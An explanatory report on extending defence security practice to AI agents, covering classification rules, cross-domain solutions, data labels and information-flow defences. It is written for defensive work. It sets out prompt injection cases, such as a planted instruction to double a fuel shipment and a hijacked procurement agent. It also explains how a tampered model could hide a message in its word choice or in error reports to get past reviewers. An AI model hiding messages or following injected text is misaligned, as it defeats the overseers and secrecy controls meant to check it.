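# Applying cybersecurity, identity and data practices to AI in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure

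## What do these security disciplines do, and where is AI now used?

A mission system is a computer system that a military, intelligence or essential-service task directly depends on. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and the operators of power, water and transport rely on these systems, and people can die if one fails or an attacker takes control of it. Over decades these organisations have learned to protect them by keeping secret networks separate, checking requests for data, testing software before release, asking a person to approve dangerous actions and planning for breakdowns. They are now putting AI models into the same systems. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States and its close allies, and even there official bodies disagree about how fast to adopt AI.

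### What the older practices protect against

A security domain is a network or system run under one classification level and one set of access rules. The Pentagon's SIPRNet, which carries secret data, and its unclassified network are separate domains. Separation keeps secrets from reaching people without clearance and keeps malicious code from entering from less trusted networks. When staff need to move information between domains, they use a cross-domain solution, a device or service that inspects each item and passes or blocks it. The separation also applies to the workforce. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a cloud service for secret data that connects directly to SIPRNet and is run by cleared US citizens.

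Separation does little against an attacker who is already inside. Zero trust is a design that addresses this by checking each access request instead of trusting a user, device or program because of its network location. It is used alongside least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the path of a single request in SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*.

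Suppose a clerk with a government laptop wants to open a personnel database. A small program on the laptop intercepts the request and sends it to the policy decision point, which consists of a policy administrator and a policy engine. The administrator passes the request to the engine, which grants or refuses access based on who the clerk is, whether the laptop has its current patches, what the access rules allow and whether there are reports of attacks under way. The engine also logs the decision. If it grants access, the administrator sends connection details, such as a network address and a session key, to the policy enforcement point, which here consists of the program on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The program and the gateway then connect and begin exchanging encrypted data. The administrator closes the connection when the work ends, or sooner if the clerk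 fails to log in again when asked.

NIST compares the older arrangement to an airport, where everyone passes one checkpoint and is then trusted throughout the terminal. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource it protects. NIST's scheme also covers applications and other non-human requesters, so in principle it covers AI agents. But a checkpoint cannot apply rules to anything that has already passed it, so once it lets a document through to a model, it cannot control what the model does with the contents.

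Two people on the same secret network may be entitled to see different documents, and a network boundary cannot distinguish between them. Data labels protect against items reaching the wrong person within the network. A data label is a machine-readable marking that states how sensitive an item is and who may receive it, and it works only if it is correct. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary at the Pentagon, complained in an October 2026 memo that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications" and trap data where others cannot use it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In an earlier notice, the Air Force described high error rates, frequent overclassification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Feinberg's remedy is an AI pilot, with a first limited version due within 180 days.

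New software and later updates can introduce flaws or hidden back doors into a mission system. DevSecOps means building, security-testing, releasing and monitoring software in one continuous, largely automated process, so that each change goes through the same checks before it reaches users. To grant an authority to operate (ATO), an official reviews the evidence about a particular system and formally accepts the risk of running it, which makes a named person accountable for that decision. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a briefing from the Pentagon's network agency, explains that a Pentagon provisional authorisation for cloud computing covers one service offering, not the company that sells it.

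Some actions are too dangerous, or too hard to reverse, to leave to software or to one junior employee. Human approval is a decision by an accountable person to let a particular action go ahead, such as opening a valve or firing a weapon. A permission, by contrast, is a technical right to read data or perform an action. A supply clerk may have permission to send orders and still need approval for a particular order. Approval protects against mistakes and misuse by whoever proposed the action, but only if the approver has enough time and information to say no. It also leaves a record of who decided.

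Operational resilience, the last of the practices, is the ability to keep an essential task going through failure or attack and to recover afterwards. Planners assume that some defence will fail, so they prepare spare equipment, backups and manual procedures, and rehearse using them. Microsoft runs its secret cloud from three regions more than 500 miles apart, so a single fire or flood is unlikely to disable all three.

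### Models, agents and what is different about them

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which on their own can only take in text and produce text. An AI agent is software in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person directing each step. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot could only draft for a person to send. Agents usually also have a memory, outside sources of data and some means of planning, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The five countries share intelligence under the name Five Eyes.

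A model's training does not include this morning's reports or an organisation's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The US Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on a curated collection of approved Army procedures to tell a recruiter which waiver an applicant needs, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

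Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, and it can arrive in content the model fetches. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that monitors email and downloads malware because an attacker hid instructions in a phishing message. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads during a search.

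Prompt injection works because instructions and data share one input. A well-written database program receives a customer's name in a slot that the software never treats as a command. A language model has no such slot, so the operator's rules, the user's question and the fetched documents arrive as one run of text, and only training inclines the model to obey some parts and just read the others. Operators can filter the input for suspicious passages, but the Five Eyes agencies claim only that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Older controls that check a file's origin or scan it for malicious code can pass a document whose harm lies in its wording.

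An agent can also respond to the same prompt with different actions, partly because the model picks at random among likely continuations and partly because the surrounding text and conditions change. Testing can therefore only estimate how often the agent fails. If an agent fails on average once in every 1,000 tasks, a team that runs 100 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures (0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.90), yet an organisation that then gives the agent 10,000 tasks should expect about ten. Even 300 tests without a failure show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. These figures assume that real tasks resemble the tests, and an attacker will look for inputs that do not.

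One AI agent can serve many people while using its own permissions for all of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through it, changes contracts and approves payments that ordinary users cannot access. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The attack takes longer to discover because the logs record a trusted agent taking permitted actions. The agent would also pass a zero-trust identity check at every step, unless the check took account of who had made the request.

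An agent combines all three of these properties in one program that can also act. None of them is wholly new. Programs confused commands with data long before language models, and administrators have had trouble with shared service accounts for years.

### Where the models are running

The most visible deployment is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff of the US Department of Defense access to commercial models. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since a 2025 executive order.) It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and more than 3 million potential users, including service members, civilian employees and contractors. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The armed services have also adopted it. The Marine Corps, for example, has made it its enterprise AI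 platform (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*).

Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. The Department of War counted more than 1.3 million users after five months (*The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*). By early July, it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In late September, a senior official said it had had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

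The number of agents is less certain. In May the department claimed that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands", while ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports more than 100,000 custom agents when the platform had 1.7 million users. The two figures may count different things. Some agents may be little more than saved instructions for a routine job, such as filling out travel forms, which is one early use of ChatGPT on the platform. Others do more. According to MeriTalk, an Army officer said in November that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. This is a single case, reported by the leader of the team that built the agent.

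GenAI.mil's three model families are cleared for Impact Level 5 on the scale the Pentagon uses to decide which data a cloud service may hold. In the next step of the rollout, the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX and Oracle to put their AI on networks at Levels 6 and 7, for what it called "lawful operational use".

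| Impact Level | What the data is | AI rollout announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Information approved for public release, and some other low-sensitivity material | |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information: not secret, but with legal or policy limits on sharing | |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil |
| 6 | Classified information up to SECRET | Agreements with eight companies, May 2026 |
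| 7 | The most highly classified systems | The same eight agreements |

DoD (2025), the department's security guide for cloud providers, has headings for Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 but not for Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls "a semi-official term". The same report noted that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts and that the Pentagon had given no date for the models' arrival, so the agreements show intent more than use. AI was already on classified networks before these agreements. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, Anthropic's Claude ran there as part of Maven, a military data and targeting system from Palantir, but the Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over terms of use.

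Outside the United States, NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. In civilian infrastructure, the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that it would install a generative AI tool at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Staff use it to search technical documents, not to run the reactor. The Five Eyes agencies write that agentic systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but they don't name any deployments.

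### Two official answers

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that organisations should treat AI security as part of their existing cyber security, extending the controls they already have instead of founding a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems that run on hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats. They also say that organisations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

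The agencies hold that established controls carry over to AI agents, but also that agents should stay away from sensitive work. Their account of the risks helps explain this caution. They concede that governance built for people does not always translate to agents, that security tools for agents have gaps and that standards are immature. On this reading, the established controls are the right place to start, but nobody yet knows how effective they will be for agents.

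In its January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) instead prioritised "unleashing experimentation" with leading American models throughout the department and "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers", which it regards as leftovers from older technology and ways of fighting. The memo centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and includes data-access mandates that the law firm Holland & Knight calls aggressive in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates," as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, and told the department's AI office to define measures of deployment speed within 30 days and report on them at least monthly.

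The case for deploying AI quickly is serious. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argues the department has used too little AI and needs to integrate it rapidly across its whole workforce. Delay can also harm people if slow paperwork leaves a unit without parts or warning. The department has kept some of its older security procedures, since the models on GenAI.mil went through the Impact Level process. The weakness of the case is that monthly figures measure the speed of deployment, which gives managers a reason to hurry, but not how often the deployed systems go wrong.

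The positions differ most clearly over the choice of tasks. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, summarising a Pentagon press release of January 2026, describe an "Agent Network" for campaign planning, battle management and decision support. It is hard to call any of those uses low-risk. A strict reading of "non-sensitive" would also rule out many agents on GenAI.mil, because Level 5 exists for sensitive unclassified data. Both positions come at least partly from within the Pentagon, since the US National Security Agency, which helped to write the guidance, is part of it.

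### A planning assistant

In this invented example, a military headquarters runs an AI agent as a planning assistant on a SECRET network. The agent reads intelligence reports, supply records and public news, and drafts supply orders for the logistics staff.

The Defense Logistics Agency, which handles roughly 13 billion transactions, is preparing its supply data for AI so that planners can spot shortages earlier, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Early warning matters because some weapon parts take two to five years to procure and deliver. A commander following the January strategy would want such an assistant soon, but one following the Five Eyes advice would not give an agent this job, because the intelligence reports are secret and a wrong order could leave troops short of fuel.

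Each of the older practices applies to the assistant in some way. News from the internet has to pass through a cross-domain solution to reach it. The intelligence reports carry labels that limit which logistics officers may read them. The assistant has its own permissions, an official has to accept the risk of running it, a person may have to approve each order, and the staff need another way to order fuel when it stops working. But a reporter's article, a secret assessment and an officer's request all end up in the same input. If someone has planted an instruction in the article to double the fuel shipment to one depot, the cross-domain solution may detect nothing wrong with the file, and the resulting draft order may look normal.

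## Can AI work across classification levels without leaking secrets?

The planning assistant can act on a planted news article, and it can also leak a secret out of its network by copying something from an intelligence report into a message for people without clearance. In the 1970s, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, wrote rules for the US Air Force to prevent both. An AI model can work under those rules, but everything it writes must then be at least as restricted as everything it has read. Lowering the restriction afterwards requires either a person or a very rigid message format.

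### No reading up, no writing down

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) describes a computer as a set of subjects, which are running programs that act for users, and a set of objects, such as files. Each subject has a clearance, each object has a classification, and both have need-to-know categories, such as the name of a project. Under the rule known as "no reading up", a program may read a file only if the program's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification and it has all of the file's categories.

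Limiting what a program may read doesn't prevent leaks on its own. A program with a SECRET clearance could read a secret file and copy a paragraph into an unclassified one, where anybody could read it without breaking the rule. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, explained that the system should refuse to let a program read a higher file while writing to a lower one, whether or not it has copied anything, because it might move information between them. The lower file's recorded level would then no longer match its contents, and the system would have lost control of the secret. Bell gave each program a current level. The program may read files at or below that level, add to files at or above it, and edit only files exactly at it. This is "no writing down", which the original papers call the star property.

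Bell also thought the rule was too strict for programs that never mix information from different levels. He exempted these "trusted" subjects, provided that someone first demonstrates that they will not leak this way. A cross-domain solution needs this kind of exemption because it reads on the secret side and writes on the unclassified side. A language model is a poor candidate for the exemption because it produces each word from everything in its input, and nobody can demonstrate that it will keep the levels apart.

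These rules protect only secrecy. They allow an unclassified web page to flow into a secret system, even if an attacker wrote it. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) reversed the rules to deal with tampering. An item's integrity level reflects how much damage its sabotage could do. A program may read only items at or above its own integrity level and change only items at or below it. Unreliable material then cannot reach an important file, even through a chain of programs.

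Biba also offered two looser versions. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy item it has read, and it can no longer change anything above that level. He called this "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and has to restart to recover. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but it must itself check what it reads.

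If an organisation enforced strict secrecy rules and strict integrity rules using the same levels for both, a program could read only items exactly at its own level. The secrecy rules would stop it from reading anything above that level, and the integrity rules would stop it from reading anything below. MITRE left open whether the two scales should use the same values.

### Through a cross-domain solution

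Suppose a logistics officer on a SECRET network wants to send a fuel status message to a contractor on an unclassified one. A cross-domain solution between the two networks first ends the officer's network connection and extracts the message. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a Pentagon briefing, contrasts this with a firewall, which joins networks at the same level. A cross-domain solution allows only a few services, such as email and file transfer, and forwards no internet traffic directly.

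The device then compares the message with a written definition of its format. If the definition allows three fields, the device rejects a message that has a fourth field, a comment or a small program attached. Content filters look for malicious code, forbidden words and labels that do not permit release. Some filters rebuild the file from its visible contents, which leaves behind anything hidden in the original. If the rules require it, a release officer then reads the message and decides whether to send it.

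The message may cross on a data diode, an optical link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can return. Nick Bachicha, who leads work on these systems at Sandia National Laboratories, lists diodes alongside "sneakernet", carrying the data across by hand. For an upward transfer, a diode strongly guarantees that nothing secret comes back along the same path. For a downward transfer, it stops an attacker on the unclassified side from sending anything up the link, but keeping secrets out of the message still depends on the filters and the release officer.

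American cross-domain solutions must meet requirements called Raise the Bar. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, these are meant to apply to all cross-domain solutions that protect classified US government information or are sold for export. Green Hills Software, a vendor in this market, dates their first publication to 2018, and Adam writes that the office updates them every year. A device must be on the office's approved list before anyone deploys it. Laboratories test every feature of a new device and later test any changes to it. Further checks follow at the installation site, and officials renew the device's accreditation each year.

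Adam estimates that developing a new device takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. That pace suits stable filtering rules, but it would be hard to keep up if the filter were a language model that its supplier replaced every few months.

Filters are most reliable when the message has a fixed format. If a message has three fields with ten allowed values each, there are only 1,000 possible messages. A reviewer can list them all and decide in advance which are safe to release, and the filter only has to check each message against the list.

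No reviewer can check every 200-word summary that a model might write. Even if the model had only two suitable words for each position, there would be 2 to the power of 200 possible summaries, a number with 61 digits. The filter therefore has to look for signs of secret information in the text. It can find the code name of an operation, but it will probably miss a paraphrase that describes the operation without naming it.

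The choice of words in a summary can also conceal a message. A model that chooses between two words 200 times can encode 200 bits, or 25 characters of ordinary computer text, which is enough for a map reference and a time. A release officer would see only normal prose. This would take deliberate tampering. A model that has not been tampered with is more likely to leak by including a detail that gives away a source. A second model could review the summary, but the summary could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer.

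### The label on a model's answer

Since nobody can tell reliably which inputs shaped an answer, the cautious course is to assume that all of them did. The output's label must be at least as restrictive as the least upper bound of the input labels, which is the lowest label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. With ⊔ for "least upper bound" and ⊒ for "at least as restrictive as", the rule is:

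label(output) ⊒ label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input n)

Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* traces the theory behind this idea to the rules for information flow that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents and shows how to combine lists of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read something derived from both.

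Suppose the planning assistant's headquarters is American and its allies are the other four Five Eyes countries. The assistant reads three reports before drafting a fuel order.

| Item | Level | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Report on port traffic | Unclassified | Anyone |
| Assessment of threats to convoys | SECRET | Cleared staff from all five countries |
| Report from an American source | SECRET | Cleared American staff |
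| Draft fuel order | SECRET | Cleared American staff |

The highest classification among the three input reports is SECRET, and only cleared American staff may read all three, so the order is marked SECRET and restricted to those staff. This applies even if the order contains only a quantity, a depot and a date, all based on the unclassified port report, because the rule depends on what the model has read. As a result, an allied officer who has to deliver the fuel cannot see the order.

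This is over-classification, and it can build up. If the assistant keeps the American report in its memory, only Americans may read anything it writes for the rest of the day. Combining sources can also leave fewer readers than any one source had. If Britain and the United States may read one report, and Canada and the United States may read another, only the United States may read an answer that combines them. Over-classification was already frequent in the Air Force when people chose labels by hand, and a machine that always chooses the safe label would add to it. Staff in a hurry may then retype the order on a lower network, which defeats the purpose of the label.

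The assistant can avoid some of this by starting each job with an empty memory and fetching only documents that the intended reader may see. Here it could write the delivery order from the port report alone and do the threat analysis in a separate session. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a method by other researchers that estimates which inputs influenced an answer, then has the model rewrite the answer from those inputs alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the other documents are no longer in the model's input. Otherwise, a person with the authority to downgrade the order has to read it and decide.

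### When a news article enters the same context

Suppose the assistant also reads a public news article that arrived through a cross-domain solution. The article is unclassified, so the least upper bound of the secrecy labels is still SECRET, for American staff only. But the article's integrity is uncertain, because anyone might have written or altered it. If the only integrity labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", anything derived from both kinds of material is untrusted, so the fuel order becomes untrusted.

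Biba's strict rule would not let a trusted assistant read the article, which is safe but defeats the purpose of an assistant that follows the news. Under the low-water-mark policy, the assistant could read the article but could not then send orders to the supply system until it restarted with an empty memory. The ring policy would let it read the article and continue sending orders, provided it checked the article itself, which a language model open to prompt injection cannot do reliably.

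Biba also described an audit version that blocks nothing but records the lowest integrity level of anything that could have influenced a file. For the planning assistant, this would attach a note to the fuel order that public material had been in the model's input. A supply officer could then compare the quantity with the stock records before approving the order. The note would show the officer which orders need a closer look, but it would not stop an attack.

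### Tracking labels inside an agent

Researchers have since found a way, called information-flow tracking, for an agent to use untrusted material without letting that material determine its actions. Software around the model labels data, carries the labels forward as the agent works, and checks them before each tool runs.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took this approach in CaMeL (2025). One model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate model, with no access to tools, reads the untrusted documents. Kolluri and colleagues note that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return, because it exists before the documents arrive. CaMeL's checks also consider where data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits email and so cannot stop an injected prompt from leaking secrets in a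 plausible message. The paper also criticises the choice of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. Suppose an officer asks the planning assistant to summarise the news about a port and add the summary to the evening brief. The planning model calls the news tool, which returns an article labelled "untrusted". Showing the article to the planning model would make the model's context untrusted too, so FIDES stores the text under a variable name and shows the model only that name.

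The planner passes the name to a second model, which has no tools, and asks for a summary. FIDES stores the summary under another name. When the planner asks to add the summary to the brief, FIDES checks the policy and replaces the name with the text. Only the second model reads the article's instruction to double the fuel shipment. The instruction could spoil the summary, but that model has no tools for ordering fuel.

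FIDES enforces two basic policies. The first requires that both the decision to take a consequential action and the sensitive details of that action, such as the recipient, come from a trusted context. The second requires that everyone who will receive a message be allowed to read its contents. The second policy would keep the American-only fuel order out of an email to a British depot. This would limit the harm from an injection, although the policy would not detect the injection itself.

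Some tasks depend on what the document says. The assistant can't choose a route, for example, without checking whether the road to the depot is closed. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so the article can influence the plan by only one bit. Fixed-format messages in cross-domain solutions use the same principle. An attacker can still cause the assistant to treat an open road as closed, but cannot give it a new instruction.

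Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in emails, files and web pages. FIDES stopped every attack in the set when suitable policies were switched on. When the policies were off, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding the data is not enough without the policy checks.

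Agents with this protection complete fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss at up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo, based on the CaMeL and FIDES papers, but argue that the comparison is unfair to the protected agents. The earlier tests counted a task as failed when the policy blocked an action, even if a person might have approved it, while the unprotected agents could act without restriction. Many commercial agents already ask a person before taking consequential actions.

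They therefore counted how many tasks each agent finished without help, and how many approvals it needed on the tasks it did finish. They also introduced PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES. Its planner receives the labels and policies in advance, so it can look for a plan that the policies allow. It must give a reason before reading untrusted text. It can also ask a person to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals, but any planted instruction the person overlooks is then treated as trusted.

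The table gives their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini model. The last figure is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Same agent with labels and policy checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

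The protected agents do better on this count because the labels show which actions are safe to allow without asking. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA finished fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2 per cent against 75.7 per cent) but needed about half as many approvals.

A second test, WASP, used simulated versions of the websites GitLab and Reddit. Attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. That result was almost guaranteed, because the tasks were posting a comment or upvoting a post, and the agent never had to read what other users had written. A planning assistant that weighs reports would usually have to read text written by others.

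Overlapping teams at Microsoft built both systems, and Microsoft ran the comparisons itself. None of the tests involved networks at different classification levels. The completion rates also depend on the models used, which are now old. The protection against injection depends much less on the model, because ordinary software makes the final check. Defences that train a model to resist injection, or use another model to detect it, lack this advantage. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attackers beat one combination of such defences every time and got past 12 others with similar ease.

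The guarantee holds only if the labels and policies are correct and the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. FIDES does not protect against a disloyal officer or a tool whose description contains a hidden instruction. It also doesn't stop mistakes that happen without an attack, such as an order for the wrong depot.

Information can also leak through the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent refreshes a public weather page only when a secret report mentions a troop movement. The request contains no secret text, but someone monitoring requests to the page could guess that a movement is coming. Costa and colleagues exclude this kind of leak from their guarantee, along with clues from timing. To stop it, the system would have to block almost every outward action once the agent had read anything secret, which they judge too restrictive to be useful.

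Other work in 2026 has tried to track influence more closely. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two such methods. NeuroTaint tracks influence through both models and ordinary software, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive details of a tool call. If such methods prove reliable, an agent could give its answers less restrictive labels, but it could then release a secret if the method missed an influence.

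### Models going up, logs coming down

Bell and LaPadula's rules allow an unclassified model to move up to a secret network, and a data diode can stop anything from flowing back. The danger is to integrity rather than secrecy. A cross-domain solution can check that a model file, which takes up 140 gigabytes for 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, has the right structure and contains no ordinary program. A digital signature can show that it is the file the supplier sent. Neither shows how the model will behave, so the buyer needs other evidence that nobody tampered with the original model or any later update.

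The output-label rule applies to everything the model produces on the secret network and to its logs, which may contain officers' questions, extracts from secret reports and the model's answers. If the model fails, a supplier without clearance cannot read the logs to find out why. Engineers with clearance can investigate on the secret network, or staff can try to reproduce the fault with invented data and send that to the supplier instead.

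Another possibility is a fixed-format error report with three fields, for the software version, the type of fault and the part of the day, each with ten allowed values. A reviewer could approve all 1,000 possible reports in advance. But if the model can influence which faults occur, it can still use the reports to send out information. Each report carries about 10 bits, so one report a minute would carry roughly 1,800 characters a day, about a page of text. One report a day would carry little more than a single character. The reviewer therefore has to limit how often reports go out as well as what they can contain.

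An organisation that tries to avoid all this by leaving the model on the unclassified network and letting staff use it from their secret terminals can still leak secrets through prompts. Adam describes the access solutions that make this setup possible, which are the most widely deployed type of cross-domain solution. They send the screen image up to the secret terminal and send keystrokes and mouse movements down to the unclassified network. This works well for reading public websites, but with a chatbot the keystrokes are the prompt, so an officer who types in a detail from a secret report sends it to the unclassified network.

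## Do data labels still protect information once a model has read it?

Moving the chatbot onto the secret network stops officers from typing secrets into an unclassified chatbot. But everyone on the secret network can then question the same model, including a British liaison officer who is allowed to read the assessment of threats to convoys but not the report from the American source. Labels can enforce that restriction until software passes the text to a model. After that, the secret's safety depends on the choice of which text to give the model. An organisation that trains a model on its documents makes that choice once for all users.

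### Labels bound to documents

Data-centric security attaches protection to each item of data, so the protection still applies when the item moves to another network or country. NATO has two standards for this. STANAG 4774 sets out how to write a label, which gives the policy it follows, the classification and any further limits, such as the countries that may receive the item. STANAG 4778 sets out how to bind the label to the data, and NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) covers bindings of several types and strengths.

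In a cryptographic binding, software computes a hash of the document, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single letter. It puts the hash and the label into one record and signs the record with a secret key. The receiving system recomputes the hash and checks the signature, and the check fails if someone has edited the document or replaced "SECRET" with "UNCLASSIFIED". A valid signature shows who attached the label and that neither the document nor the label has changed since, but not that the label was right.

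The system then has to compare each label with the user's clearance, a check described by Isode (2026), which sells military messaging software. A policy file sets how the two must match and, as Isode explains elsewhere, can translate another organisation's labels into local ones.

Attribute-based access control, or ABAC, is a more general version of this check, which NIST set out in SP 800-162. It decides each request from properties of the reader, the item and the surroundings, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) summarises it. A Navy official quoted by FedTech (2025) gave a homely example, in which only cafeteria staff can update a file tagged as the lunch menu. For the reports at the headquarters, a rule might be:

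```
Allow reading if
    the reader's clearance is at or above the document's classification
    and the reader's nationality is on the document's release list
    and the reader is assigned to the document's operation
    and the reader's device is on the SECRET network.
Otherwise refuse.
```

The British officer meets every condition for the convoy assessment. The officer does not meet the second condition for the American report, so the system refuses access to it. These checks work well when people open whole files, but retrieval-augmented generation splits files into pieces.

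### One report on its way to an answer

Suppose the headquarters adds the 30-page American report to the planning assistant's library. Ingestion software extracts the text from the file. If the signed label is in the file's wrapper, a simple extraction tool will lose it, because the tool keeps only the words. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes a design from the software company Red Hat that copies ownership and access details into the library at this stage, so that every fragment later made from the text inherits them. The design relies on nobody being able to change those details afterwards.

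The software then splits the report into passages of a few hundred words. The original signature covers the whole report and cannot verify a passage on its own, so the library needs either a new binding between each passage and its label or a database that its users cannot tamper with. If every passage inherits the label of the whole report, nothing leaks, but the British officer may lose access to 29 pages that are safe for them to read because of one paragraph about the source. American classified documents normally carry a marking on each paragraph. Keeping those markings makes more of the report usable, but a passage that spans two paragraphs must take both sets of restrictions.

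Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. An attacker who obtains the vectors can train a decoder to turn them back into text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies of RAG defences. In one of them, encrypting the vectors cut the similarity between the recovered text and the original from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale. Another decoder recovered almost nothing from clinical notes because it worked poorly on medical language. Military jargon might offer the same accidental protection, but only until an attacker trains a decoder on it.

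Deleting a report may not remove it from the index. Some indexes only mark the report's vectors as deleted and keep them until an administrator rebuilds the index. Until then, a decoder can still recover text from them. The index therefore needs the same protection as the documents, and withdrawing a report has to include a rebuild.

When an officer asks about threats to the convoy, the assistant turns the question into a vector too and fetches the nearest passages, whether or not the officer is allowed to read them. Arceo and Narsing tested a library shared by several organisations. Without a permission check, the search returned another organisation's data in 98 to 100 per cent of probes. Checking attributes stopped these leaks and added little delay.

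### Checking before the search or after it

The assistant can apply the ABAC rule before the search, so that it searches only the passages the officer may read, or it can search everything and then discard the forbidden results. Filtering after the search is easier to add to an existing search engine, but it leaves fewer results. If the officer may read a tenth of the library, and permission is unrelated to relevance, the ten best passages will include only one permitted passage on average, so the assistant would have to fetch about 100 to find ten.

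A separate index for each group of readers avoids the waste, but it has to store a shared passage once for every group (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026, *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*). The paper adds that one index with a late check is more efficient for a reader who is allowed to see most of the library. Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, cited by GovCon Wire, prefers a single index with strong attribute filters because separate stores can lose context. Separate networks already keep SECRET and unclassified libraries apart, so at the headquarters this choice mostly concerns access by nationality and project.

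The late check also lets forbidden text leave the database before anything removes it. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which fetching first and checking later exposed unauthorised material in 86.1 per cent of queries. In the AI memory tests reported in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), however, one such filter kept every forbidden item from the model. But a late check has to work every time, and until it removes the forbidden text, that text can end up in a log or an error message.

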